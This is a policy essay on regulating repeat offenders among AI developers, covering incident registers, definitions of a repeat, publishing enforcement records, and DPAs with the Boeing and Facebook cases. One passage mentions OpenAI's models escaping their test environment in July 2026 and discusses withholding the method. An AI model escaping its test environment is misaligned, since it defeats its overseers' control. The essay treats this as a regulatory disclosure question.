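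Some campaigners want the US government to run its own database. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, told Bloomberg Government that companies could investigate a shared root cause if they could see several incidents together. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that sweeping requirements would burden firms and produce information of little use, and he preferred to focus on critical incidents. The two positions are compatible if a regulator demands all seven fields for serious incidents and much less for near misses. It could then check the public databases for incidents that firms had failed to report.

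### How repeats disappear from the record

The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from Bartlett, Ransley and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate crime in Australia*. They took the three largest listed companies in each of 11 industries and identified their subsidiaries from annual reports. They searched for all 1,941 companies in regulators' registers, court decisions and news stories from 2010 to 2015. They found 161 offences, of which subsidiaries had committed 149 (92.5 percent). In one consumer staples group, the parent had no offences and three subsidiaries had 25, so a regulator that searched only for the parent's name would have missed all 25.

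An acquisition can hide a company's record or unfairly transfer it to the buyer. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to give minimal weight to an acquired company's earlier misconduct if the buyer has fixed the causes and brought the company into a sound compliance programme. Prosecutors are to give it no weight if the buyer discovered the misconduct while vetting the purchase, reported it and qualifies for a declination. These rules are sensible because well-run companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid buying badly run ones. The regulator should still keep the old entries linked to the acquired business, since the same engineers may still be building the same model.

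AI companies can also combine without an acquisition. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the chatbot developer Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company. A register of corporate ownership wouldn't show that connection. If a developer with a record made a similar deal, the regulator would have to note where its models and senior staff had gone.

Models change names far more often than companies do. A developer may release an update under a new name, a deployer may sell the same model as its own product, and other firms may train it further for a special purpose. Each entry should therefore record both the original model and the product, because either could contain the fault.

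A single fault can also affect many deployers. If three hospitals each report one injury to a different authority, each injury looks like an isolated event. But once someone connects them, the regulator shouldn't treat the second and third as repeats if all three happened before the developer had settled any case. This distinction matters in the Australian data, where 161 offences came from only 38 episodes of misconduct. One utility group ranked second by number of offences, with 38, but joint sixth by number of episodes, with three.

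### Same firm, same model, same cause or same duty

The broadest definition counts any violation a firm commits after a settlement as a repeat. This would include firms whose management is careless about everything, but eventually also most very large firms, simply because they do so much.

A rule that counts a violation as a repeat only if it involves the same model is easier to apply, but developers can easily avoid it. They replace their models so often that the one in the settlement may be off the market before the next violation.

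Asking whether two incidents have the same cause comes closest to showing whether the firm fixed the problem, which is what most people want to know. But the answer depends on how broadly someone describes the cause. "Inadequate testing" would connect almost any two AI incidents, while "an error in the March training data" would connect hardly any. The regulator can reduce this problem by writing the cause into the settlement, before anyone knows what the next incident will be.

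The last option is to ask whether the firm broke the same legal duty again. Lawyers can usually answer this from the documents. However, one uncorrected fault can lead a firm to break several duties, and a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care, can cover unrelated violations.

### How existing regimes decide

American prosecutors have moved between broad and narrow definitions of a repeat. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco told them to consider all of a company's earlier misconduct, whether or not it resembled the new case. The Justice Department included criminal, civil and regulatory actions, in the United States or abroad, against the company's parent, divisions, affiliates and subsidiaries.

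Business groups objected. In *The Monaco Memo*, a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, Stieglitz and Kuwana (2022) argued that companies would now fear punishment for unrelated conduct, however old, and would be less willing to report themselves. Their main example was NatWest Markets, part of a British banking group. Prosecutors demanded a guilty plea from the firm partly because of two civil settlements in which it and its parent had admitted nothing. Prosecutors grouped these settlements with a case in which an affiliate had pleaded guilty.

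The point about admissions is strong, because a firm may settle a weak case against it to avoid the cost of a trial. Bartlett and colleagues also counted settlements without admissions as offences, so the same doubt applies to some of the research.

Monaco answered part of the criticism in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022). Prosecutors would still consider a company's whole record but give less weight to older cases, using the ten- and five-year look-back periods that the department still uses. They would give the most weight to recent U.S. criminal cases and to misconduct under the same managers. They would also consider whether the old and new cases had the same root cause, and what the company had admitted. The law firm Davis Polk read the instruction about admissions as a response to the complaint about settlements in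 which companies admitted nothing.

A firm's unrelated violations may also matter, because varied offending tends to point to a problem with the whole firm, as Kluin and colleagues argue. For example, a regulator that counted only PG&E's gas violations would have found no repeat when the company's power line started the fire in Paradise. But there is little research on varied offending, so the case for looking at unrelated violations is stronger than the case for giving them full weight.

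The manual for federal prosecutors still follows the 2022 approach but narrows what they request by default. Under Monaco's memo, companies had to be ready to list their criminal resolutions from the past ten years and their civil and regulatory ones from the past five. Prosecutors should now request only the criminal list and any pending investigations, although they can ask for more. The department therefore depends partly on the company to supply its own record.

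A separate policy determines which companies can expect to avoid charges by reporting themselves, and it defines a repeat more narrowly. Under the version the department's Criminal Division issued in May 2025, an earlier case was an aggravating circumstance if it was criminal, came within the last five years and involved similar misconduct. Law firms disagree about the version that has applied across the department since March 2026. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* quotes it as covering a criminal case "either within the last five years or otherwise based on similar misconduct". ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Announces Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for All Criminal Cases* says the earlier case must both be recent and involve similar misconduct.

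Paul, Weiss is probably right, because ArentFox Schiff's wording closely matches the 2025 policy, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* also describes the new treatment of repeat offenders as broader. The difference is large. If a company reports that its staff paid bribes, a tax conviction four years earlier or a bribery settlement with prosecutors eight years earlier would count against it only under the 2026 wording.

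Neither version of the policy counts civil or regulatory settlements as repeats, which would limit its use for AI. Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement would count, but its consent order with NHTSA would not. If most early AI cases end in civil settlements, a developer could have several and still not be a repeat offender.

European competition law has a simpler test. Under the European Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines, a company is a repeat offender if it continues or repeats "the same or a similar infringement" after the Commission or a national competition authority has found one. The Commission can then raise the fine. The test applies to the whole economic unit, and EU courts presume that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns.

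"Similar" can be read very broadly, and there is no fixed look-back period. When the Commission fined Danone over a 1990s Belgian beer cartel, it treated the company as a repeat offender because of decisions from 1974 and 1984 about glass. The EU's highest court upheld this approach in 2007. The products and probably most of the managers had changed, but the company had again broken the ban on agreements that restrict competition. An AI rule this broad would treat two late incident reports as repeats even if they concerned different models.

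### Four incidents under six definitions

Suppose a law requires developers to report serious harm promptly and truthfully, and to correct faults they know about. Alder is a parent company with two subsidiaries, Alder Health and Alder Labs. Birch is a single company. Their models cause four incidents at three deployers.

| Incident | Developer | Model | Deployer | What went wrong | Duty the developer broke |
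|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. March 2027 | Alder Health | Triage | North Hospital | The model underrated chest pain in younger women | Correct a known fault |
| 2. April 2027 | Birch | Scribe | North Hospital | The model left an allergy out of a patient's notes | Report promptly |
| 3. February 2028 | Alder Labs | CareRank, which is Triage under a new name | South Hospital | The model underrated chest pain in younger women | Report truthfully |
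| 4. June 2028 | Birch | Lender | West Bank | Old data led the bank to refuse hundreds of loans wrongly | Report promptly |

Alder Health and Birch both reach civil settlements over the first two incidents before the end of 2027. Neither developer had settled anything before those incidents, so they can't be repeats. Whether the other two are repeats depends on the definition. The last four rows of the next table treat Alder and its subsidiaries as one firm.

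| Definition | Is incident 3 a repeat? | Is incident 4 a repeat? | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same legal entity | No | Yes | Birch |
| Same corporate group | Yes | Yes | Alder and Birch |
| Same model, by name | No | No | None |
| Same model, by origin | Yes | No | Alder |
| Same cause of harm | Yes | No | Alder |
| Same legal duty | No | Yes | Birch |

The same four incidents produce every possible list of developers. A database that recorded only deployers would be even worse, because North Hospital would appear twice and seem to be at fault, although it broke no law.

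Under the American policy on self-reporting, neither developer would be a repeat offender, because both earlier settlements were civil. Under a rule like the EU's, Birch would be a repeat offender, but Alder would be one only if an official decided that a false report was similar to a failure to correct a fault.

A reasonable rule for AI would count violations across the whole corporate group and treat one as a repeat if it has the same cause or breaches the same legal duty as an earlier settled case. Alder would qualify because it injured a second patient through a fault it had already settled over, and Birch would qualify because it twice failed to report on time. The regulator should keep other violations on file and give them less weight, unless a group has many more of them than similar firms whose systems are used about as much.

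Five years would be a sensible look-back period for most violations. That covers several generations of models, but a firm's managers and testing habits can outlast a model. The period shouldn't expire while a promised correction is unfinished. It should run from the settlement to the date of the new misconduct, not the date the regulator discovers it, because otherwise a firm could escape the rule by hiding a violation long enough.

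## Publishing the record

Once a regulator can tell which firms have broken the law again, it has to decide who else may see the record. Publishing it might make a named firm behave better, because customers, investors or employees could leave. It might also make other firms more careful, to avoid being named. Both effects are worth having, but only the first would directly reduce repeat offending, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the second.

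### Workers and neighbouring firms

The best evidence on other firms comes from American workplace safety. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers couldn't aim for one side of it, and the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

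After a press release, inspectors found 1.68 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. This was a 73 percent drop from the average of 2.3 without a press release, and it showed little sign of fading over three years. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more, which is still large but shows that the estimate depends heavily on the method.

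The results for the named workplaces are much less certain. When inspectors returned, they found an average of 2.54 violations at workplaces below the cutoff and 1.40 fewer at those above it. However, regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 20 to 30 percentage points. For press releases to explain the whole difference, each would have had to prevent roughly five to seven violations. That is hard to believe when workplaces below the cutoff averaged fewer than three, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference.

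Publicity can also change which workplaces get inspected. If a press release encourages workers to complain about smaller hazards, inspectors will find fewer violations per visit even if nothing has improved. Johnson therefore repeats the comparison in an online appendix, leaving out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident. The difference shrank to 0.64 violations, with a margin of error that includes zero.

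Employers seem to have acted because they were worried about how their workers would react. In areas where unions were common, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within ten kilometres. Where unions were rare, it made no difference. Violations of the rules named in the press release fell no more than violations of other rules, so managers don't appear to have been looking for hints about what inspectors would check next.

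This makes it risky to expect the same results in AI. OSHA's press releases told workers about dangers to themselves, whereas most people harmed by an AI system don't work for its developer. AI researchers have bargaining power because they can easily find another job, but they have less personal reason to use it when a report concerns an injured patient. Hospital nurses who have to work with a faulty triage model are more like the workers in OSHA's case. The American Economic Association, in an article on Johnson's study, adds that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may make press releases less effective, and that regulators could try social media.

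### Investors

US mining companies' safety records were already on a government website when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The act required SEC-registered companies to repeat the information in their financial reports, and to file a separate notice whenever an inspector found an imminent danger. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the new reports led to about 11 percent fewer safety citations and 13 percent fewer injuries. Productivity fell by 0.9 percent, which suggests that the improvement cost the owners some money.

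Investors reacted to the notices even though the facts were already public. When a citation appeared in an SEC notice as well as on the website, the typical fall in a company's share price was 1.4 percentage points larger, and mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order.

Unlike the press releases, these reports covered each company's own record, so the study comes closer to measuring the effect on a named firm. But it averages over careful and careless companies and doesn't follow them from one violation to the next. The act's effect is also hard to separate from that of an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people three months before the act passed. The mine belonged to a listed company, so the explosion may have alarmed listed companies more than private ones.

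The practical lesson for AI is to publish the record where people already look. For example, a regulator could require publicly listed developers to include final orders in their financial reports, though this would do little about privately owned start-ups.

### Customers

Bank customers respond strongly to a published order. American bank regulators kept most of their enforcement orders secret until 1989. When one regulator proposed publishing the orders in 1985, only 57 of the 768 letters it received were in favour, and banks warned that depositors would panic. Congress required publication in 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed.

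*Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) studies the change by comparing banks under secret orders with banks under published ones. It identifies the secret orders mainly from documents that regulators published when an old order ended after 1989. Compared with banks under secret orders, those under published orders lost between 3.2 and 7 percent of their deposits and improved their capital ratios and loan quality. *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, by the same researchers, found that the money went mostly to neighbouring banks and came back in the years after the order ended.

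Publicity also seems to have caused some weak banks to fail. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that banks with orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail once the orders were public. The research doesn't measure repeat violations, and the failures would make them harder to measure, because a failed bank can't reoffend. The 1989 law also made many other changes during a banking crisis, so comparing outcomes before and after it can't isolate the effect of publication.

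A public record does less when customers don't read it. Anyone can look up an American financial adviser's disciplinary history online. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used these listings to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The paper describes a third of them as repeat offenders in its abstract but a quarter in its introduction.

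About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to employ more people with misconduct records and to be slower to dismiss staff for new misconduct. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary savers than at those serving wealthy or professional investors. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them.

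This doesn't prove that publicity fails, because the data included no unlisted advisers for comparison. Misconduct might have been worse without public listings. The study also follows individuals, not firms. Still, something similar could easily happen in AI. If large hospitals dropped a developer after a published violation, the developer could sell the same model to small clinics that have nobody to check its history.

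### The regulator itself

Officials also behave differently when the public can see their work. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) found in the final version of *Observing Enforcement* that bank regulators issued more orders after 1989, stepped in sooner and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. They acted sooner and more often in counties with more newspapers per person. According to Chicago Booth, the orders also became 46 percent longer and contained more boilerplate.

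An AI register could therefore show more violations in its first years simply because officials became keener to act. They might also concentrate on chatbots that journalists write about and neglect models that developers use only internally. The regulator could limit both problems by publishing how many reports it received, how many it investigated and how long each stage took. Readers could then distinguish changes in the regulator's work from changes in firms' conduct.

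### The American registry that closed before it opened

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried to build a public registry aimed at repeat offenders among "nonbanks", companies such as mortgage firms and payday lenders that offer financial products without being banks. It proposed the registry in December 2022 and issued the rule in June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Rule Requiring Public Reporting of Non-Bank Enforcement Orders*.

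The rule applied to most nonbanks under a final public order, dated 2017 or later, for breaking consumer protection law. Each had to register the order and submit a copy. Many of the larger ones also had to name an executive to sign a yearly statement on whether the company had found any breaches of the order. The CFPB planned to publish the orders but not the statements.

The bureau argued that orders were scattered across courts and agencies, so officials could easily miss a company that had broken the law in several states. Consumer groups agreed. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund said a central record would help regulators and the public "identify repeat offenders", according to the trade publication Dodd Frank Update.

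Industry groups objected that most of the orders were already online, many in a licensing database run by state regulators. They pointed out that companies often settle without admitting wrongdoing, and that a company with one order hasn't repeated an offence. They also thought the annual statement would scare people away from compliance jobs, because a false one could lead to prosecution.

The CFPB reversed its position on the registry under new leadership in 2025. In April it said it would not prioritise action against companies that missed future deadlines, in May it proposed repeal, and on 29 October the repeal took effect. In *Registry of Nonbank Covered Persons Subject to Certain Agency and Court Orders* (2025), the bureau called the registry's benefits speculative and said they didn't justify the cost to companies or the $2.5 million and 10,400 staff hours a year it expected to spend.

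The CFPB's registry did not run long enough to produce evidence on reoffending. Its first registration deadline fell in January 2025, less than three months before the bureau stopped pressing companies to comply. About 250 companies opened an account and about 110 registered an order, and the bureau considered the data too incomplete to use. The public probably never saw the registry, since Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Formally Eliminates Registry of Nonbank Legal Proceedings* (2025) describes it as a database that "was set to show" settlements and violations.

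The strongest objection was that nobody had shown reoffending to be common. The 2024 rule mentioned nearly 350 enforcement actions against nonbanks but cited only six cases as evidence that companies broke earlier orders, five against nonbanks and one against a bank. State regulators said they had seen no widespread problem. The bureau could have counted the repeats in its own files before asking thousands of companies to fill in forms. But nobody has a good count partly because the orders are scattered.

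The argument that the orders were already public is weaker. Mining records were public too, and repeating them in financial reports still seems to have reduced injuries. But investors saw the mining records in documents they already read, and it is much less clear that borrowers would have visited another government website. Even the agency that issued the 2024 rule didn't expect many borrowers to use the site regularly.

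An AI regulator can avoid several of these problems. Agencies could send their own orders to the register, so firms wouldn't have to file anything. The register could label each entry by how the case ended and use the term "repeat offender" only for firms that meet a definition. Its legal basis also affects how easily it can be removed. The CFPB created its registry by its own rule and, less than 16 months after publishing that rule, removed the registry by another. Congress required by law that bank orders be published, and that requirement is still in force.

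### What governments publish about AI incidents now

The main official records of AI incidents that name companies cover physical products. NHTSA publishes data from the crash reports that makers and operators of automated vehicles have to file. California's motor vehicle department posts collision reports from companies testing driverless cars. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, some of which use AI. It warns that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm. The OECD's monitor is also official, but it relies on news stories.

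Much less official information is available about the most capable models. California must publish an anonymised annual summary of critical safety incidents, starting only in January 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. New York's reporting duty hasn't started. In the European Union, most of what the public knows about the German wiki incident comes from OpenAI, outside researchers and journalists, not from the Commission.

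Many countries have little to publish. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Four kinds of record

An AI regulator will hold raw reports, incidents it has confirmed, final orders, and promises that firms haven't yet kept. These deserve different treatment.

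| Record | What to publish | Whom to name |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports and near misses | Quarterly totals by type of system and cause | Nobody |
| Confirmed serious incidents | A short account of the harm, its cause and the response | The product, version and developer; the deployer only if its own conduct contributed |
| Final orders | The order, with narrow deletions, and how the case ended | Every firm the order binds, and its parent |
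| Unfulfilled corrective actions | The promise, the deadline and the progress so far | The firm that made the promise |

Raw reports are the least suitable part of the record to publish with firms' names. A firm may file a report before it knows whether its system was responsible, and it may have many reports only because its system is heavily used. But publishing nothing would be unfair to careful firms. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame a whole sector for the harm its least responsible company causes. Publishing the number of reports per hour of use for each type of system would help without identifying any firm.

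Confirmed incidents are harder to decide on, because many involve no violation. The reason to name the product is that other users may be at risk. In the triage example, a second hospital can't protect its patients from a faulty update if the regulator says only that "a medical AI system" injured someone. Naming the product also identifies the developer, so if the developer broke no rule and reported the injury on time, the regulator should say so in the account.

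The hospital's name adds much less, and fear of publicity might stop its staff from reporting. The regulator should leave the name out unless the hospital ignored a warning or used the model in a way the developer had forbidden. It should also make sure the injured patient hears about the incident directly.

Sometimes the regulator won't know which firm to name. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which reports on a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, describes how confidentiality clauses typically stop developers and deployers from seeing each other's data. Each can then plausibly blame the other. Until the regulator has seen both sets of logs, it should name the product and describe the cause as unknown. A law could also forbid contracts that prevent either firm from giving its logs to the regulator.

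Final orders should nearly always be public, since an official has already established the violation or settled the case. Each order's entry should show whether a court decided the case, the firm admitted the facts, or the firm settled without admitting them. If a court later overturns the order, the correction should be as prominent as the original entry.

Publishing firms' unfulfilled corrective actions would probably reduce recidivism more than publishing any other part of the record, although no study has tested this directly. Johnson mentions a theory that a firm with a damaged reputation may have little reason to improve if it can't show the public that it has improved. A list of overdue corrective actions lets it show this, because the firm comes off the list when it does the work. Deposits returned to banks after the orders against them ended, which suggests that customers notice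 when a problem is over.

Alder Health, the imaginary developer from the previous section, settled a case over its triage model. If it had promised to check every update separately for women by 31 January 2028 and missed the deadline, the register would have shown the promise as overdue in February. The register would also have listed CareRank as another name for the same model, so South Hospital, which used CareRank, could have suspended it or asked for the missing results before a second patient was injured.

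### Keeping firms willing to report

Publicity is itself a penalty, so it affects a developer's decision to report an incident. In the earlier example, reporting and fixing a fault cost $4 million, while staying quiet carried a 20 percent chance of paying both a penalty and $3 million for the repair. Without publicity, reporting is cheaper if the penalty exceeds $17 million.

Now suppose that publication also costs the developer $10 million in lost sales, whether the incident comes to light through its own report or an investigation. Writing P for the penalty in millions of dollars, reporting is cheaper only if:

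4 + 10 < 0.2 × (P + 3 + 10)

The penalty for concealment now has to exceed $57 million. At the $30 million used in the earlier example, the developer would do better to hide the incident. A regulator that names firms in confirmed incidents therefore needs a heavier penalty for concealment or a better chance of discovering it. The increase needed may be smaller, because customers will probably react more harshly to an incident that a firm tried to hide.

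Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that reporting could also expose firms to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a firm that learns from reported incidents and makes improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. That would help a developer only if it fixed the fault it reported. Near-miss reports are mainly useful for learning, so it is better to leave names out of them altogether.

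### Trade secrets, security and mistakes

Firms can reasonably keep some details private. Readers don't need a model's code, its training data or a customer's contract to understand that an update gave women the wrong priority. But a broad exemption for business secrets can make a register almost useless. Tesla, for example, has kept descriptions of its crashes out of NHTSA's public data by claiming they contain confidential business information, so readers can see that a crash happened but not how. A regulator should make the firm justify each deletion and never accept one that hides the harm or the promised correction.

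An account of how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026 would be useful to other developers, but exact instructions might help someone repeat the attack. The regulator could publish the basic facts of an incident at once and hold back the method until the developer has fixed the weakness. It should set a limit, perhaps 90 days, after which the developer has to justify any further delay. For models that people have already downloaded, a complete repair may be impossible, so the regulator would still publish the warning immediately but might have to keep the method secret for much longer.

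Secrecy also creates security risks. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when a company hides a computer break-in, its customers don't know about it but the attackers do.

To reduce false accusations, the regulator should show the firm a draft and give it about two weeks to correct the facts or add a short reply. The firm shouldn't be able to veto publication, and the regulator shouldn't have to wait for the firm's reply before issuing an urgent safety warning. If the cause is still in dispute, the regulator should note that in the entry and give the date of the next update.

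The regulator also has to get the record to people who can act on it. It could send alerts to every known deployer of an affected model and require public hospitals, schools and agencies to check the register before they buy a system. Small clinics and ordinary users, like the financial advisers' customers, are less likely to check, so the developer should have to show them a warning inside the product until a serious fault is fixed.

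## Choosing the form and terms of a settlement

A public register can show that a firm is late in meeting a commitment only if the settlement set a specific task and a deadline, which many settlements don't do. Researchers have mostly studied the legal form of settlements, but the failures at Boeing and Facebook had more to do with the terms.

### What each form leads to

| | Guilty plea | DPA or NPA | Consent order |
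|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Yes | None if the firm keeps the terms | None, because the case is civil |
| Outside approval | A judge | A judge for a DPA, with little power over its terms; usually nobody for an NPA | A judge, if the agency has sued |
| What the firm admits | The crime | Usually the facts | Often nothing |
| After a breach | The judge can punish a breach of probation | Prosecutors can pursue the original charge | The agency can seek a penalty for the breach |

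In the United States, the fine doesn't depend much on whether prosecutors settle through a guilty plea or through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or non-prosecution agreement (NPA). *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) covers 212 settlements between federal prosecutors and American listed companies from 2001 to 2018. The average penalty was $71 million for the 127 DPAs and NPAs and $88 million for the 85 guilty pleas, a difference that could easily be chance.

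A DPA mainly lets a company avoid a conviction, which can cause it to lose licences and government contracts. Prosecutors often cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed with the loss of 28,000 jobs after they charged it over its work for Enron. A 2013 study by Markoff, which Shirley describes, found that none of the companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 went out of business as a result. This is only partly reassuring, because prosecutors may have offered DPAs to the companies that a conviction would have destroyed.

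### Whether firms reoffend less after a DPA

Shirley tested this with a difference-in-differences design. She measured how each company's record changed after its first settlement, then compared that change between companies that signed a DPA or NPA and companies that pleaded guilty. The tests cover 2003 to 2018 and use settlements from 2003 to 2016. The table shows how the chance of each outcome in a given year changed, in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two forms had the same effect.

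| Outcome | After a DPA or NPA | After a guilty plea | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that federal prosecutors charged | Down 14 | Up 2, possibly by chance | 0.04 |
| Misconduct in an SEC accounting case | Down 8 | No change | 0.12 |
| Violation penalised by another agency | Up 7 | No change | 0.12 |
| Accounts later corrected for fraud or similar reasons | Up 3, possibly by chance | Up 6 | 0.31 |

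Companies that signed DPAs had fewer later prosecutions and SEC accounting cases than companies that pleaded guilty, but more regulatory violations. Only the gap in prosecutions is clear, and it disappears when Shirley looks at financial crimes alone. In that group, the chance of a prosecuted crime fell by 18 percentage points after DPAs and 21 after guilty pleas, although the second figure is very uncertain because only 18 of the pleas concerned financial crime. Regulatory violations rose after both. SEC accounting cases, however, fell by 10 points after DPAs for financial crime and rose by 8 after guilty pleas, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

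Shirley suggests that the reforms written into DPAs may explain the drop in prosecutions. But she found that DPAs requiring a compliance programme had no significant benefit over those that didn't, which counts against that explanation.

The type of crime could account for some of the drop. Prosecutors settled 84 percent of the financial cases with DPAs or NPAs, but 30 of the 34 environmental cases with guilty pleas. Shirley's measure of crime also appears to include the offence that led to the settlement. A bribery scheme can run for years while an illegal discharge may last a day, so the company that paid bribes would show a bigger improvement after settling even if neither company offended again.

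The dates are a problem too. Shirley estimates that two to four years usually pass between the end of misconduct and its punishment, so her data probably miss many crimes from the last few years. Her source for regulatory violations doesn't give the date of the misconduct, so she assumed it happened two years before the case ended. She presents her results only as associations, and they don't show that the settlements had an effect.

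*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, is much more critical and concludes that DPAs and NPAs do not prevent corporations from breaking the law again (Claypool, 2019). Claypool looked at 535 agreements signed since 1992 and found 38 corporations that faced a new federal criminal case after signing one. Of these, 24 received at least one more DPA or NPA.

Claypool's count shows that the agreements sometimes fail, but without a comparison group it can't show whether they fail more often than the alternatives. Suppose 200 companies signed agreements and 38 of them (19 percent) reoffended. The agreements would look helpful if 30 percent of similar companies reoffended after pleading guilty, but harmful if only 10 percent did. Shirley's data show why this matters, because most of the repeat offenders had signed DPAs, yet the comparison with guilty pleas favoured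 DPAs.

Claypool's findings about enforcement don't need a comparison group because they describe what prosecutors did. The Justice Department punished a breach only seven times, extending the agreement in four cases and prosecuting in three. Claypool lists 21 other corporations that apparently broke their agreements without consequences. Twelve faced a new case before the agreement expired, and nine within 18 months afterwards. Some of these may not have been breaches, since a case brought during an agreement can concern older conduct. If all 21 were, prosecutors punished seven of 28 breaches, or a quarter. That is well above Claypool's figure of 1 percent, which is a share of all agreements, but still low enough for a company to risk a breach.

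### The cost to the firm

A DPA is supposed to spare employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), in *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, a draft marked preliminary, compared 109 companies that signed DPAs or NPAs with 496 that the government prosecuted. After three years, shareholder returns, adjusted for general market movements, were 21.4 percentage points lower at the companies with agreements than at the prosecuted companies. Sales growth was 11.2 points lower and employment growth was 11.0 points lower.

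The draft treats these results as evidence that DPAs fail to protect innocent people, but they could also mean that the agreements stopped the misconduct. A company that wins contracts by paying bribes will lose sales when it stops, and it will need fewer workers. The draft doesn't measure reoffending, so it can't distinguish losses caused by a burdensome agreement from losses caused by giving up a profitable crime. Prosecutors also chose which companies received agreements, and those companies may have had worse prospects from the start.

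### The argument over DPAs

The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan made a case for DPAs in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* (2017). They argue that fining the company isn't enough when the managers who run its compliance system benefit from keeping it weak, for example because detecting a crime would cost them a bonus. A prosecutor can then usefully impose specific duties and punish managers' failure to carry them out, even if nobody commits another crime.

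Prosecutors should therefore impose such duties only on firms where managers have this conflict, and Arlen and Kahan criticise them for imposing the duties more widely. An AI regulator could look for the conflict in how developers pay and promote their managers. If a developer's executives earn a bonus for releasing a model by June, and the head of safety reports to one of them, a fine on the company probably won't change much.

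Critics object that prosecutors and companies negotiate DPAs in private and that American judges have little say over the result. In Canada, a superior court has to approve an agreement before it takes effect. Critics also say that prosecutors may know little about running a company, and that if large companies expect a DPA, the threat of conviction no longer deters any of them, including those that prosecutors have never investigated. Neither Shirley nor De Franco and colleagues could test this last objection, because they studied only companies that the government had already caught.

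### Boeing after 2021

Boeing's main promise in its settlement was much broader than the crime it was charged with. According to the charge, two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The company agreed to run a compliance and ethics programme to prevent and detect violations of US fraud law throughout its operations.

The agreement ran for three years. In January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The blowout was a manufacturing failure and the agreement dealt with fraud, so it was not in itself a breach. That May, more than three years after the agreement began, prosecutors declared a breach over the compliance programme.

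In December 2023 the federal appeals court expected a breach to lead to a trial or a guilty plea, according to the Justice Department's case page. Instead, prosecutors settled for a negotiated non-prosecution agreement after the judge rejected the guilty plea.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, commented that an NPA is "as good as it gets" for a company, short of prosecutors declining the case. It sets out the cost to Boeing:

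- A criminal penalty of $487.2 million. Boeing had already paid half of this in 2021, so it owed another $243.6 million.
- About $445 million for the victims' families, on top of an earlier $500 million.
- About $455 million of investment in safety, quality and compliance.

Breaking the agreement doubled Boeing's criminal fine but left the company with no conviction and no pending charge. Some of the settlement money also went to work that a careful aircraft maker would have wanted to do anyway.

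Boeing's breach even weakened the families' legal position. A court had found in 2023 that prosecutors broke the law by not consulting them about the original agreement. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the original agreement had stopped binding anyone once Boeing violated it, leaving nothing to challenge. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The NPA lasts two years, and the judges confirmed that prosecutors can bring back the original charge if Boeing breaks this agreement too.

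### Facebook's two orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company also broke a more specific rule or statute. Its 2012 consent order with Facebook, which settled charges that the company had misled users about who could see their information, therefore carried no fine. Without admitting wrongdoing, Facebook agreed not to misrepresent its privacy settings, to get users' consent before overriding their settings, to run a "comprehensive privacy program", and to hire an outside assessor to review it every two years for 20 years.

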